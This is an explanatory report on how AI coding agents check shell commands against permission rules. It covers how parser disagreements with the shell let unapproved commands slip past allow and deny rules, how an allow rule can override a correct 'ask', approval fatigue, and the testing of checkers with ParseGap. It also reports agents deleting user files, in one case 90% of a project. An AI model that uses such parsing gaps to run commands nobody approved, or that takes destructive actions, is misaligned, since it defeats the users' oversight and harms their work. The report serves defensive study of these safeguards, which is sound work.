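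A rule is text in which `*` stands for any other text. Anthropic points out that `Bash(ls*)` matches `lsof` while `Bash(ls *)`, with a space, doesn't. `Bash(git log *)` covers only git's history command, but `Bash(git * main)` has the `*` where the subcommand goes, so it can match any git subcommand with any options. Claude Code warns about such an allow rule at startup.

Claude Code removes certain words from the front of a command before comparing it with the rules. Some are *wrappers*, programs or shell features that run another command given to them as an argument. The fixed list contains `timeout`, which stops a command after a set time, along with `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, `command`, `builtin` and `noglob`. A rule for `npm test` therefore also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. Claude Code removes `xargs`, which builds a command from its input, only if `xargs` has no options.

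Claude Code treats other programs that start commands more strictly. No prefix rule can approve `watch`, which repeats a command at intervals, so Claude Code asks for approval in the mode where a person reviews commands. Claude Code doesn't remove `npx` or `docker exec` before matching rules either, but a broad rule for one of them covers whatever it runs. Anthropic advises users to write rules that name both the tool and the inner command.

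An allow rule skips a variable assignment at the front of a command only if the variable is on a list of known safe ones, such as `NODE_ENV`, which tells JavaScript programs whether they are running in a test. A deny or ask rule skips any assignment. The stricter allow rule makes sense because a variable can change what a program does, and overlooking one matters more when the result is an approval.

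Claude Code can run a command from its built-in read-only set, such as `tail`, without a rule, but it has to check for more than separators. It allows an unquoted wildcard in `ls *.ts` because every option of `ls` is read-only. It asks for approval if the wildcard is in a `find` or `sort` command, since a file's name could look like an option that writes or deletes something. It also asks when a string changes directory and then runs `git`, because git can run scripts stored in the directory it works in, and when a string changes `PATH` or `IFS`, which controls how the shell splits words.

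Redirections go through a separate check. Claude Code treats the file after `>` as if the agent had asked to edit it directly, so a rule that allows `git commit` doesn't also allow writing its output to an arbitrary file. It skips this check for `2>&1`, which names no file and only sends error messages to the same place as ordinary output. Anthropic added the check on files after `<` in version 2.1.257, and a similar one for `tee`, a program that copies its input to a file, in version 2.1.269.

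### Two commands through three procedures

Two ordinary commands show how much the result depends on the procedure. One runs a project's tests with a one-minute limit and then displays the state of the repository:

```
timeout 60 npm test && git status
```

The other sets a variable, runs the tests and keeps the last 20 lines of output, including error messages:

```
NODE_ENV=test npm test 2>&1 | tail -n 20
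```

Suppose that the user's only rule permits `npm test`. For GitHub's procedure, which checks program names in compound commands, take this to be a rule for `npm`. The published procedures then give these results:

| Procedure | Command | What it extracts | Is the user's rule enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | With `timeout` | `timeout`, `git` | No, neither name is `npm` |
| GitHub | With `tail` | `npm`, `tail` | No, `tail` needs a rule |
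| Codex | With `timeout` | `["timeout", "60", "npm", "test"]` and `["git", "status"]` | No, neither list begins with `npm test` |
| Codex | With `tail` | `bash`, `-lc` and the whole script as one item | No, the list begins with `bash` |
| Claude Code | With `timeout` | `npm test` and `git status` | Yes, because `git status` is read-only |
| Claude Code | With `tail` | `npm test`, with its redirection, and `tail -n 20` | Yes, because `tail` is read-only and `2>&1` names no file |

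A command with a "no" in the table may run without a prompt. Codex's allow rules let commands run outside its sandbox, so a command without a matching rule may still run inside it. Other checks in the products could also change the outcome.

The user could add rules until all the commands passed, but some of those rules would permit more than others. Under GitHub's procedure, the first string needs rules for `timeout` and `git`, and a rule that permits `timeout` doesn't limit what `timeout` runs. In Codex, the user could permit `timeout 60 npm test` specifically. For the string with `tail`, a precise Codex rule would have to contain the entire script, and it would stop matching if the agent asked for 30 lines instead of 20. A shorter rule that ended at `bash -lc` would match every script that Codex doesn't split.

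Claude Code gets both strings right without further rules because Anthropic built in more knowledge of particular programs. Each addition brings an assumption that can fail. Removing `timeout 60` is correct only if Claude Code identifies the same start of the inner command as `timeout` does. The same applies to how it reads every option of every program in the read-only set. Codex makes fewer such assumptions when it splits a script, so its rules help with fewer of the commands that agents write.

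### VS Code, Zed and OpenCode

These three agents also divide a compound command before applying rules, but they differ in how rules match and which rule prevails:

| Agent | What a rule is compared with | Form of the rule | If several rules match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Each argument list | A list of leading words | The strictest decision applies |
| Claude Code | The text of each command | Text with `*` | Deny, then ask, then allow |
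| VS Code | Each command, or the whole line on request | A prefix or a regular expression | Ask takes priority over allow |
| Zed | Each command | A regular expression | Deny, then confirm, then allow |
| OpenCode | Each string its scanner returns | Text with `*` and `?` | The last matching rule applies |

According to Microsoft, the VS Code runtime can approve a read-only or sandboxed command before the user's rules apply, and a rule can't then force a prompt for it. For the remaining commands, a plain rule such as `npm run lint` covers the command with any further arguments, while the regular expression `/^npm run lint$/` covers it only without them.

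Zed's regular expressions give users more control but also make mistakes easier. An allow pattern without `^` can match anywhere in a command, so a pattern meant for `cargo test`, the test command for Rust projects, could also match another program that has those words among its arguments. Zed provides a tool for testing patterns before use. Zed also lists more than a dozen compatible shells, including PowerShell and fish, whose grammars differ from bash's. Finding the separators correctly in all of them takes more work than in bash alone, and the documentation doesn't describe how Zed does it.

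OpenCode's *Permissions* describes a scanner, based on tree-sitter by default, that can return several strings for one compound command. OpenCode applies the last matching rule to each string. It blocks the whole command if any string is denied, and otherwise prompts the user if any result is "ask". An experimental scanner can replace tree-sitter, but OpenCode doesn't run the two side by side, so it can't use a disagreement between them as a warning.

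The order of OpenCode's rules can determine whether a command runs. If a user denies `aws *` and then allows `aws s3 ls`, OpenCode runs the listing, whereas Claude Code blocks it. If the rules are in the opposite order, OpenCode blocks it too. OpenCode's built-in policy begins by allowing every action, so extracting shell commands doesn't affect their approval until a user, an administrator or a particular agent's configuration adds a stricter rule.

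## How does a wrong parse become an approval nobody gave?

If a checker's list of the commands in a string omits one that the shell will run, the checker can approve the string without comparing that command with a rule.

### The condition for a safe approval

Let *s* be a string with no variables or wildcards, so we can ignore expansion. Let *C*(*s*) be the set of simple commands that the shell might run for *s*, including commands after `&&` or `||`, which it may skip. Let *P*(*s*) be the set of commands that the checker extracts from *s*, and let *A* be the set of commands that the allow rules and the built-in list cover. Two commands count as the same only if they have the same words in the same order.

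The checker approves the string when every command it extracted is in *A*. With ⊆ for "is contained in", this is:

approve(*s*) if and only if *P*(*s*) ⊆ *A*

The user wants a slightly different test, *C*(*s*) ⊆ *A*, in which the rules cover every command the shell might run. The checker can't apply that test because it has only its own list. But an approval is still safe if the list leaves nothing out:

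*C*(*s*) ⊆ *P*(*s*)

If this holds and the checker approves, then *C*(*s*) ⊆ *P*(*s*) ⊆ *A*, so the rules cover everything that runs.

To be safe under every possible set of rules, a checker needs *P*(*s*), the commands its parser finds in the string *s*, to include every command the shell will run. Suppose the shell runs a command *c* that is missing from *P*(*s*), and a user's rules allow exactly the commands in *P*(*s*). The checker approves the string, and *c* runs although no rule permits it. The same mistake is harmless for a user whose rules also allow *c*, so the severity of a parsing fault depends on the user's rules.

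*P*(*s*) may also contain commands that the shell won't run. Because the rules have to cover every command in *P*(*s*), an extra one can turn an approval into a prompt, but not the reverse.

Li uses a narrower definition for testing. A violation occurs only if the checker allows a string and bash does something the policy prohibits when it runs that string. Li calls the violation a parse divergence if the approval was possible because the checker and bash parsed words or command boundaries differently. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but it can miss faults that would matter under another user's rules, because a string doesn't count if the overlooked command does only what the current policy permits.

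### An invented shell with two separators

A hypothetical shell has two programs, `look`, which displays files, and `erase`, which deletes them. The shell starts a new command at `+` and at `%`. The checker was written before the shell's developers added `%`, so it treats `%` as an ordinary word. The user's only rule allows every command that begins with `look`.

| String | What the shell runs | What the checker finds | Result |
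|---|---|---|---|
| `look plan + look map` | `look plan` and `look map` | The same | Runs, as the rule intends |
| `look plan + erase map` | `look plan` and `erase map` | The same | Prompt, as the rule intends |
| `look plan % erase map` | `look plan` and `erase map` | `look plan % erase map` | Runs, although no rule permits `erase map` |

In the last row, the checker finds a single `look` command with four arguments. The rule covers that command, so the string runs and deletes `map`. The rule is reasonable and the checker applies it correctly, so the error is in the parse.

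The prefix rule contributes to the wrong approval because it accepts any words after `look`, including the hidden command. If the user had allowed only the exact command `look plan`, the longer command wouldn't have matched and the user would have got a prompt.

Suppose an update makes the checker recognise `%` but also makes it split at commas, which this shell treats as ordinary words. The shell runs `look plan , map` as one command with three arguments, while the checker reads it as two commands, `look plan` and `map`. No rule covers `map`, so the user gets a needless prompt.

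Strictly speaking, the checker has also lost a command here, since `look plan , map` isn't on its list. The loss is harmless if every rule is a prefix rule that allows commands, because a rule that covers `look plan` also covers any longer command that begins with those words. Under such rules, the list can safely contain a shortened command, provided the words it keeps are the first ones. But a user with exact rules for `look plan` and `map` would get an automatic approval for `look plan , map`, which neither rule permits.

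### Deny rules

Let *D* be the set of commands that the deny rules cover. The checker refuses a string *s* if any member of *P*(*s*) is in *D*, but it should refuse if any member of *C*(*s*) is in *D*. If *P*(*s*) omits a denied command, the checker fails to refuse a string it should have refused.

A deny rule can't catch a command the parser missed, because it is checked against the same list of commands as the allow rules. If the user of the invented shell adds a rule against `erase`, `look plan % erase map` still runs, because the checker has no command beginning with `erase` to compare with the rule.

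Li found this in real products. In two of the agents, a fault in tree-sitter's bash grammar made the parser read a second command as part of an argument to the first. One agent had a list of denied commands, 15 checks for particular programs and a check on file paths. The other had deny rules with high priority. None of these protections caught the second command, because it wasn't in the syntax tree as a separate command.

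A missed block doesn't always let the command run. If some other command in the string has no allow rule, the user still gets a prompt and may notice the problem. But if the agent is configured to allow everything except what the user denies, the command runs without a prompt.

Misread words also have different effects under the two kinds of rule. Most possible commands are in neither *A* nor *D*, so a command misread at random probably ends up outside both. Being outside *A* leads to a prompt, but being outside *D* leads to a missed block. An attacker can do better than chance by looking for a string that the checker misreads as a permitted command.

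| Parsing error | Possible effect under allow rules | Possible effect under deny rules |
|---|---|---|
| A command is missing | Unauthorised approval | Missed block |
| A command is invented | Needless prompt | Needless refusal |
| A word is misread | Usually a prompt, sometimes an unauthorised approval | Usually a missed block, sometimes a needless refusal |

### Empty lists

If *P*(*s*) is empty, the statement "every command in *P*(*s*) is allowed" is true, because the list contains no disallowed command. Python's `all` and JavaScript's `every` likewise return true for an empty list, so an approval test written in the obvious way will approve any string in which the parser finds no commands.

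Suppose the invented shell ignores a separator at the start of a line, so `% erase map` runs `erase map`. The original checker doesn't recognise `%` as a separator and treats it as a program name. Names must begin with a letter, so the checker discards the whole piece and returns an empty list. Unless the developer has handled the empty list, the string runs.

A string can have an effect even when the parser returns an empty list. In a POSIX shell, a redirection on its own can create a file or empty an existing one without starting a program. GitHub lists approval on an empty result among the ways developers might misuse its parser, and gives strings made up only of redirections or structural keywords as an example. Under its specification, an empty result must never count as permission.

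Requiring at least one command on the list isn't enough. For `look plan + % erase map`, the same checker splits at `+`, keeps `look plan` and discards the rest. The list contains one command, which the rule allows, so the whole line is approved. To avoid this, the checker would have to distinguish a piece that contains no command from a piece whose command it couldn't find. In bash, the `done` at the end of a loop contains no command, so leaving it out is correct. A checker that also leaves out pieces it can't read can lose a command without any sign.

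### Kinds of error

The examples from the invented shell were a missed boundary and a dropped part. A misread word or an overridden "ask" can also lead to an unauthorised approval.

| Error | How it could happen in the invented shell |
|---|---|
| A boundary missed | The checker takes `%` for an ordinary word, so two commands look like one |
| A word misread | The shell ignores full stops inside words and runs `er.ase` as `erase`, but the checker keeps the full stop and finds no match for its deny rule |
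| A part dropped | The checker discards text that it can't interpret and approves the rest |
| A correct "ask" overridden | The checker notices `%` and decides to ask, but a later step finds the rule for `look` and changes the answer to "allow" |

Words are easy to misread because a checker that compares them as written may be comparing a name that the shell will change.

Parts of a command often go missing when a checker rewrites the string to make it easier to parse. For example, the checker might replace a complicated expression with a placeholder. If the expression contains another command, the parser receives only the placeholder. Li traced faults in two agents to this kind of substitution or masking.

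An "ask" can be overridden even when the parse is right. In one agent that Li tested, the shell tool's check correctly detected a command nested inside another and returned "ask". The next stage compared the outer command with the user's rules, found an allow rule and changed the answer to "allow". The developers had protected "deny" from this change, but not "ask".

Allowing a rule to override "ask" is often reasonable. If the checker would ask only because no rule covers `npm test`, a rule allowing `npm test` removes the reason to ask. But a checker may also ask because the string contains something the rule doesn't address, and then the rule doesn't justify skipping the prompt. The agent in Li's test returned "ask" in both cases, so the later stage couldn't distinguish them.

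GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) and *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) attribute skipped approval prompts in Claude Code to "an error in command parsing". *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) describes hidden commands that got past the read-only check in GitHub's Copilot CLI.

### Interpretation conflict and intrusion detection

The general problem is much older than AI agents. *CWE-436*, a 2006 entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls it an *interpretation conflict*. This happens when one product handles an input differently from another and then acts wrongly because of an incorrect assumption about the other. The entry gives firewalls, proxies and antivirus software as typical cases. The October 2026 version lists a more specific entry under it for *parser differentials*, in which two parsers interpret the same input differently.

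MITRE places interpretation conflict under faulty interaction between components that each behave correctly. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, also note that the components may look free of bugs when examined separately. This is only partly true of command checkers, because the shell decides what runs. When the checker and the shell disagree about the commands in a string, the checker's list is wrong for approval, even if the checker follows its own specification. Searching vulnerability records only under interpretation conflict can miss these cases, since GitLab files the first of the Claude Code advisories under command injection.

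*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examines the same problem in network intrusion detection. An intrusion detection system searches copies of network packets for signs of an attack. It has to predict what each receiving computer will do with the packets, and an attacker can exploit a wrong prediction in two ways. In an *insertion* attack, the detection system accepts a packet that the receiving computer rejects. In an *evasion* attack, the receiving computer accepts a packet that the detection system rejects. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular detection systems on the market, and all four were vulnerable to both attacks.

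Suppose a monitor searches web requests for `phf`, the name of a program that attackers try to exploit. The search fails if an attacker inserts an extra letter that only the monitor accepts, so that the monitor reads `phxf` while the web server reads `phf`. It also fails with evasion, where the monitor misses a letter that the server accepts and reads, for example, `pf`.

Evasion corresponds to a command missing from the checker's list. Insertion shows that text the parser invents can also do harm. An extra command beside the real ones can only add a prompt or a refusal, but an extra character inside a real command changes the command being checked, so a deny rule may no longer match it.

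Ptacek and Newsham also found that making a monitor stricter doesn't fully solve the problem. A monitor less strict than the receiving computer is open to insertion, but one that is too strict is open to evasion, because it receives only a copy of the traffic and any packet it rejects still reaches its destination.

A command checker is better placed than the monitor because it sits between the agent and the shell, so a string it rejects doesn't run. It can therefore *fail closed*, which means asking or refusing whenever it can't establish what a command is. Ptacek and Newsham use the term for firewalls that block all traffic when they crash. But a checker that discards an unreadable part and approves the rest loses this advantage, because the shell still receives the discarded part.

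### Language-theoretic security

*Language-theoretic security* treats a program's inputs as a formal language and its input-handling code as a parser for that language. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) applies this to systems built from several components. If security depends on the components sharing an understanding of the messages they exchange, their parsers have to interpret those messages identically.

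An attacker asked a certificate authority, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, to certify a name with a null character in the middle. The authority read the whole name, which ended in a domain that the attacker controlled, and signed the certificate. Some browsers treated the null character as the end of the name, so they read only the first part, which was the address of a well-known payment company. The authority's check was correct for the name it read, but the browsers accepted the certificate for a different one. In the same way, a checker can correctly approve the command it reads, while the shell reads the same text as a different command and runs that instead.

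Sassaman and colleagues found such faults by giving two implementations the same input and comparing the resulting syntax trees, a method they call parse tree differential analysis. It can reveal disagreements, but it can rule them out only if it covers every possible input.

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* explains why there is often no general way to prove that two grammars describe the same language. An algorithm can decide this for simple classes of grammar, but no algorithm can decide it in every case for more powerful classes. The article also criticises Postel's law, the internet engineering principle that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Liberal parsers help different products work together, but each may repair bad input in its own way. The same problem applies to checkers that use parsers built to return something for any string, such as tree-sitter.

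*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes parser differentials from *insufficient recognition*, in which a check is too weak to validate what the program assumes about its input. A regular expression that searches a shell command for dangerous words is too weak in this sense, regardless of how its reading compares with the shell's.

### Would a better parser be enough?

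Better parsers prevent some wrong approvals, but not all. In Li's tests, five of the six agents that used syntax trees approved far fewer of the strings built from unusual syntax than the agents that used tokenisers or patterns did. The sixth let an allow rule override a correct "ask", which a better parser would not have fixed.

But a better parser still has to read every string it approves the same way the shell does, including strings nobody has thought to test. The string may not contain all the information it needs. Ptacek and Newsham call a problem *ambiguous* when the monitor needs a second source of information to solve it. For example, when two packet fragments overlapped, Windows NT 4.0 kept the older data, while Linux in some cases kept the newer data. A monitor couldn't predict which data the computer would keep without information about its operating system. A command checker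 similarly needs information about which shell will receive the string and, if aliases are on, which aliases are defined.

A parser that handles more shell features may also have more ways to be wrong. Sassaman and colleagues argue that the more elaborate an intrusion detection system's model is, the harder it is to show that the model matches its target. Likewise, each shell feature added to a checker makes it harder to show that the checker interprets commands as the shell does.

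Using the shell's own parser would remove many of the differences. Dejector, a tool that Sassaman and colleagues describe, did this for database queries by checking them with the grammar and tokeniser of PostgreSQL, the database that would receive them. But Dejector depended on one revision of PostgreSQL's parser. A command checker built from bash would likewise have to match the installed version, and it would be of little use if the agent sent the command to zsh or to a container with a different shell.

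Safe approval doesn't require full agreement, because the condition *C*(*s*) ⊆ *P*(*s*) has to hold only for strings that the checker approves. A checker could extract commands from a small part of the shell's language and ask about everything else. Its developers would have to show that it was right about that part, which is a much smaller task than matching all of bash. Sassaman and colleagues recommend something similar for databases, where an application should define the limited set of queries it needs and generate a parser for only those. For this purpose, a parser that handles less of the language can be safer than one that handles more, as long as it reliably detects what it can't handle.

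## What happens when the parser errs towards caution?

A checker that prompts the user about every command it can't parse will flag many harmless ones, because harmless commands use the same syntax as harmful ones. Each needless prompt delays the user by a few seconds. Frequent prompts may also make users less careful, and they encourage users to save rules that permit more than the command on the screen.

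### Harmless commands that cause prompts

An agent may put a comment above a command to explain it:

```
# run the slow tests too
npm test
```

The shell ignores the first line because it is a comment. A checker with no rule for comments would read `#` as the name of a program, find no rule that allows it, and prompt the user for approval. An apostrophe in the comment can cause more trouble, because a simple tokeniser may treat it as an opening quotation mark and fail to detect where the next command begins.

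Loops cause prompts when a checker doesn't look inside them. The loop `for f in a.txt b.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done` only counts the lines in two files, but Codex doesn't split scripts that contain loops, so a rule allowing `wc` doesn't apply to it.

Claude Code parses more of the shell's language, but it has limits too. According to Anthropic, it prompts the user about any command longer than 10,000 characters, and its allow rules can't approve a string such as `npm test &&`, where nothing follows the operator. It also prompts the user when a string changes directory and then writes to a file, if it can't determine which directory the file would end up in. Some of these prompts are useful, since the file might end up somewhere the user cares about, but the checker can't tell which ones because it doesn't know where the file would go.

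A parser can also mistake quoted text for a command. *Command allowlist prompting for strange commands*, a bug report about a February 2026 version of the code editor Cursor, describes a user who had allowed `git commit` but was asked for permission to run `n`. The commit message contained line breaks, which PowerShell writes as a backquote followed by the letter n. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that the parser had taken the letter for a separate command. The parser was probably reading backquotes as bash does, so two PowerShell line breaks in a row looked like a command substitution that runs a program called `n`.

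A user on Google's developer forum reported a similar problem in *Allow List fails to auto-approve commands with complex quoted arguments (PowerShell)*. A permitted command ran without a prompt when its only argument was `--version`, but not when its arguments included quoted backslashes, brackets or percent signs. The user blamed the tokeniser, which is plausible but only a guess.

A needless prompt does more harm when nobody is there to answer it. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode automatically rejects all approval requests when it runs without a user interface. Claude Code does the same for its background sub-agents, which work on part of a task for the main agent. If the parser misreads a permitted command as needing approval, the command is refused and the agent has to find another way to do the job.

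### One unrecognised part is enough

A compound command runs without a prompt only if the checker reads every part correctly and finds a rule that covers it. Suppose the user's rules are meant to permit all *n* parts, and each part passes this check with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole command then passes with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95 and four parts, that is about 81%.

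| Parts in the string | Passes if *p* = 0.95 | Passes if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

When Mak and colleagues gave models only bash on TheAgentCompany, the median number of commands per call was four. If a checker approves each safe command with probability *p* = 0.95, a session of 200 safe four-command calls would produce about 37 needless prompts, compared with 10 if each call held a single command. Its developers would have to raise *p* to about 98.7% to approve four-command calls 95% of the time, which means removing roughly three quarters of the failures on individual commands.

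The parts of a real string probably aren't independent. An agent that uses an unusual construction once may use it again in the same string, and when failures cluster this way, fewer strings fail. If each part fails 5% of the time, the share of four-part strings that pass must lie between 80%, when no two failures share a string, and 95%, when all four parts fail together. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range, so it somewhat overstates the problem. The true rate also depends on the product and the commands, so it has to be measured, as in Li's tests of the products' own checkers on shared sets of commands.

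When the checker doesn't recognise one part of a four-part command, the approval prompt still shows the user the whole string. The user has to read three parts that the rules already permit to find the one that caused the prompt, and may not be able to tell which one it was.

### Do frequent prompts make people careless?

*Approval fatigue* is the usual term for people seeing so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic used the term when it introduced auto mode, and reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. The later figure of 97% is similarly high.

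A high approval rate doesn't establish that users are fatigued, since most commands are routine. Needless prompts raise the rate even when users are just as attentive, because users should approve them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't click "yes" to everything. But users have more reason to suggest changes to a plan than to a command like `npm test`, so the gap may be weak evidence of fatigue.

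Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because it measured what people did with a command they should have refused. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the approval prompt for an ordinary command showed a clearly dangerous one instead. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

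The decline is consistent with fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, and if it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their everyday work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

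Zhong and colleagues studied 290 cases that users or researchers had reported publicly. They counted the user's side of the approval process among the causes of 105. In 80 of these, actions ran without the user reviewing them, for example because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which skips all prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information. A few cases belong to both groups.

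Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 reports to fatigue, saying that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. This is reasonable, but the counts don't prove it, because a report of a deleted folder can show that prompts were off without showing why. There is also no comparison with sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 80 make up 28% of the 290 reports, while Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts. These figures cover different products and periods, so they can't show whether skipping prompts raises the risk, but they do show that 28% isn't obviously high.

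The 31 reports with uninformative prompts suggest that fatigue isn't the only reason for bad approvals. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive user could readily approve it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on users' own reasons for how they handle permission requests. It reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Others mentioned deadlines, growing trust in the agent, or the protection of a controlled environment.

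The interviews support fatigue as one cause, but they can't show how much it contributes compared with trust or time pressure. The participants were volunteers who described their own behaviour, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is hard to reconcile with how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

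None of these studies isolates the effect of needless prompts. To do that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups different numbers of harmless prompts before the same dangerous one.

### How an approval becomes a standing rule

Many approval prompts let the user approve a command and save a rule that approves similar commands without asking again. The agent's software usually decides how broad the rule will be.

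| Agent | What it saves | How long the rule lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A rule for each simple command that needed approval, up to five | Permanently, throughout the git repository |
| Codex | A list of leading words, which Codex may propose | Permanently, in the user's own rules file |
| OpenCode, earlier version | A prefix | Until the session ends |
| OpenCode, version 2 | A prefix | Permanently, for the project |

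In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for `git status && npm test` saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` is already on the read-only list. One click can create as many as five permissions. To limit the risk, Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the new rules would allow. The rules for commands remain after the session ends, whereas a "don't ask again" approval for file edits expires with the session.

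OpenAI advises Codex users to review a proposed prefix carefully before accepting it. This is good advice, but users choose this option to see fewer prompts, so they may not review the prefix carefully.

OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how many words of a command to keep. The number for `git` is 2, so approving `git commit -m "fix login"` creates a rule for `git commit *`. The number for `npm run` is 3, because the third word names the script to run. If several entries match, the longest one applies.

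A language model generated the dictionary, and OpenCode's source code includes the model's instructions. One instruction is that options never count as words. Otherwise, a procedure that kept the first two words of `git --no-pager log` would propose a rule for `git --no-pager`, which would cover every git subcommand written after `--no-pager`.

In the version that introduced the dictionary, the code kept the whole command for any program not listed, which gives a rule that rarely applies again. But the accompanying tests checked for only the first word, and a rule that broad permits everything the program can do.

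Even a correct entry can produce a very broad rule. In OpenCode's dictionary, the number for `rm` is 1. Suppose an agent uses this dictionary and saves its rules permanently. It proposes `rm build.log`, and the user, who knows that the log is disposable, chooses to always allow such commands, which saves the rule `rm *`. In a later session, the agent mistakes a folder of test recordings for temporary files and proposes `rm -r recordings`. The rule covers the command, so no prompt appears. The parser read both commands correctly, but the rule extended the user's decision about one log file to every file.

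A saved rule can also fail to cover the command that prompted it. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex prompt for a script that checks whether a file exists, replaces one word in it and displays the result. Codex offers not to ask again for `sed -i`, the part that edits the file. Under OpenAI's published procedure, Codex wouldn't split this script, because it contains an `if`, so the new rule wouldn't match the same script next time. The rule would, however, let a plain `sed -i` command run outside the sandbox and edit any file.

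The misread commit message in Cursor could leave a rule behind in the same way. If the user had added `n` to the list of permitted commands, the prompts would have stopped. The entry would have remained after Cursor's developers fixed the parser, although no command had ever needed it. A real program called `n` installs and switches between versions of Node.js. The leftover rule would have no effect on most machines, but where `n` is installed, it would permit a program the user had never considered.

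Users can remove saved rules but have little reason to look for them, because a rule that is too broad causes no interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent systems and argues that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled way of narrowing it again. Adding a narrower allow rule doesn't help either. Claude Code combines the allow lists from its different settings files, so a short list for one project doesn't cancel a broad rule in the user's personal settings (*Stop asking me*, a guide to Claude Code's permissions, 2026). Deny rules do take priority over allow rules. The broad rules that auto mode sets aside apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

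Broad allow rules are common. In Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python, to run anything, which has much the same effect. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of the 49.5% who had written an allow rule by hand. Even if it's the latter, the two groups make up about a quarter of active users.

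### Are needless prompts a security cost?

A needless prompt can't cause an unauthorised approval, because the command doesn't run until the user approves it. It can weaken security only if users react by reading prompts less carefully, saving broad rules or turning protections off. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also report that repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it altogether, although a sandbox can otherwise reduce the need for prompts.

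These reactions make the claim credible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic attributes blanket allow rules to convenience, which fits the claim, but users might write some of them even if every prompt were useful. Approving 50 legitimate but unfamiliar commands may tire a user as much as approving 50 that the parser misread.

Suppose a checker approves a share *m* of dangerous commands without asking, and the user refuses each of the others with probability *c*. Together they stop a share (1 − *m*)*c* of dangerous commands. As a rough estimate, taking *c* from Anthropic's experiment, a strict checker that always asks stops about 5% of them once the user has already answered 50 prompts. A more permissive checker that asked so rarely that *c* stayed at 17% would stop about as many, even if it approved 70% of dangerous commands without asking.

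This calculation doesn't show that developers should build such a checker, because it assumes that prompts caused the decline and that fewer prompts would reverse it. It also shows that the prompts gave little protection in either case. If a user refuses nine out of ten dangerous commands however many prompts appear, every dangerous command that the checker lets through adds risk, and showing fewer prompts does nothing to offset it. Under prompt injection, *m* may also be close to 1, because the attacker can choose the string, so the case for fewer prompts is stronger for accidents than for attacks.

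Developers can avoid this trade-off when they can make the checker read a harmless construction correctly. For example, handling comments properly removes prompts without approving anything that the rules don't permit. Skipping the prompt because an unreadable string looks harmless could approve a forbidden command. Since each addition can introduce errors, the best constructions to add are those that are common in agents' commands and simple to interpret.

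Organisations can also restrict how users respond to prompts. Claude Code has a setting that disables the mode that skips all prompts, and administrators can enforce this setting for everyone. But unless better parsing or something else reduces the number of prompts, users will have more to answer and will still be tempted to save a broad rule.

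## How often do checkers and shells disagree in tests?

All eight coding agents that Li tested in November 2026 approved some commands that broke a read-only policy, but the rates varied widely. On one set of strings built from unusual shell syntax, the checkers approved between 1.5% and 56% of the strings they should have stopped. Li also measured how often each checker held up harmless commands, so the two kinds of error can be compared.

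### How the test works

*Differential testing* gives the same input to two programs that ought to agree and looks for differences. Li's framework, ParseGap, compares a checker's decision with what the command does when it runs:

1. Give the string to the agent's own checker, unmodified, and record whether it answers allow, ask or deny.
2. Run the same string separately in Bash 5.2, whatever the checker decided. This happens in an isolated Linux container with no network and a fresh copy of a small project.
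3. Record every program that started and every lasting change to the monitored files.
4. Compare these effects with a *reference policy*, which defines what a command may do.

A string is *active* if running it has at least one effect that the policy prohibits. The violation rate is the share of active strings that the checker allows.

A checker isn't penalised for allowing an inactive string, such as a garbled one that only makes Bash print an error message, and gets no credit for refusing it. The method also avoids arguments about whose parse is correct, because it uses Bash's behaviour as the standard. But it detects only the effects that Li chose to monitor. A permitted command that reads a private file outside the project doesn't count as a violation, although this could matter a great deal after a prompt injection.

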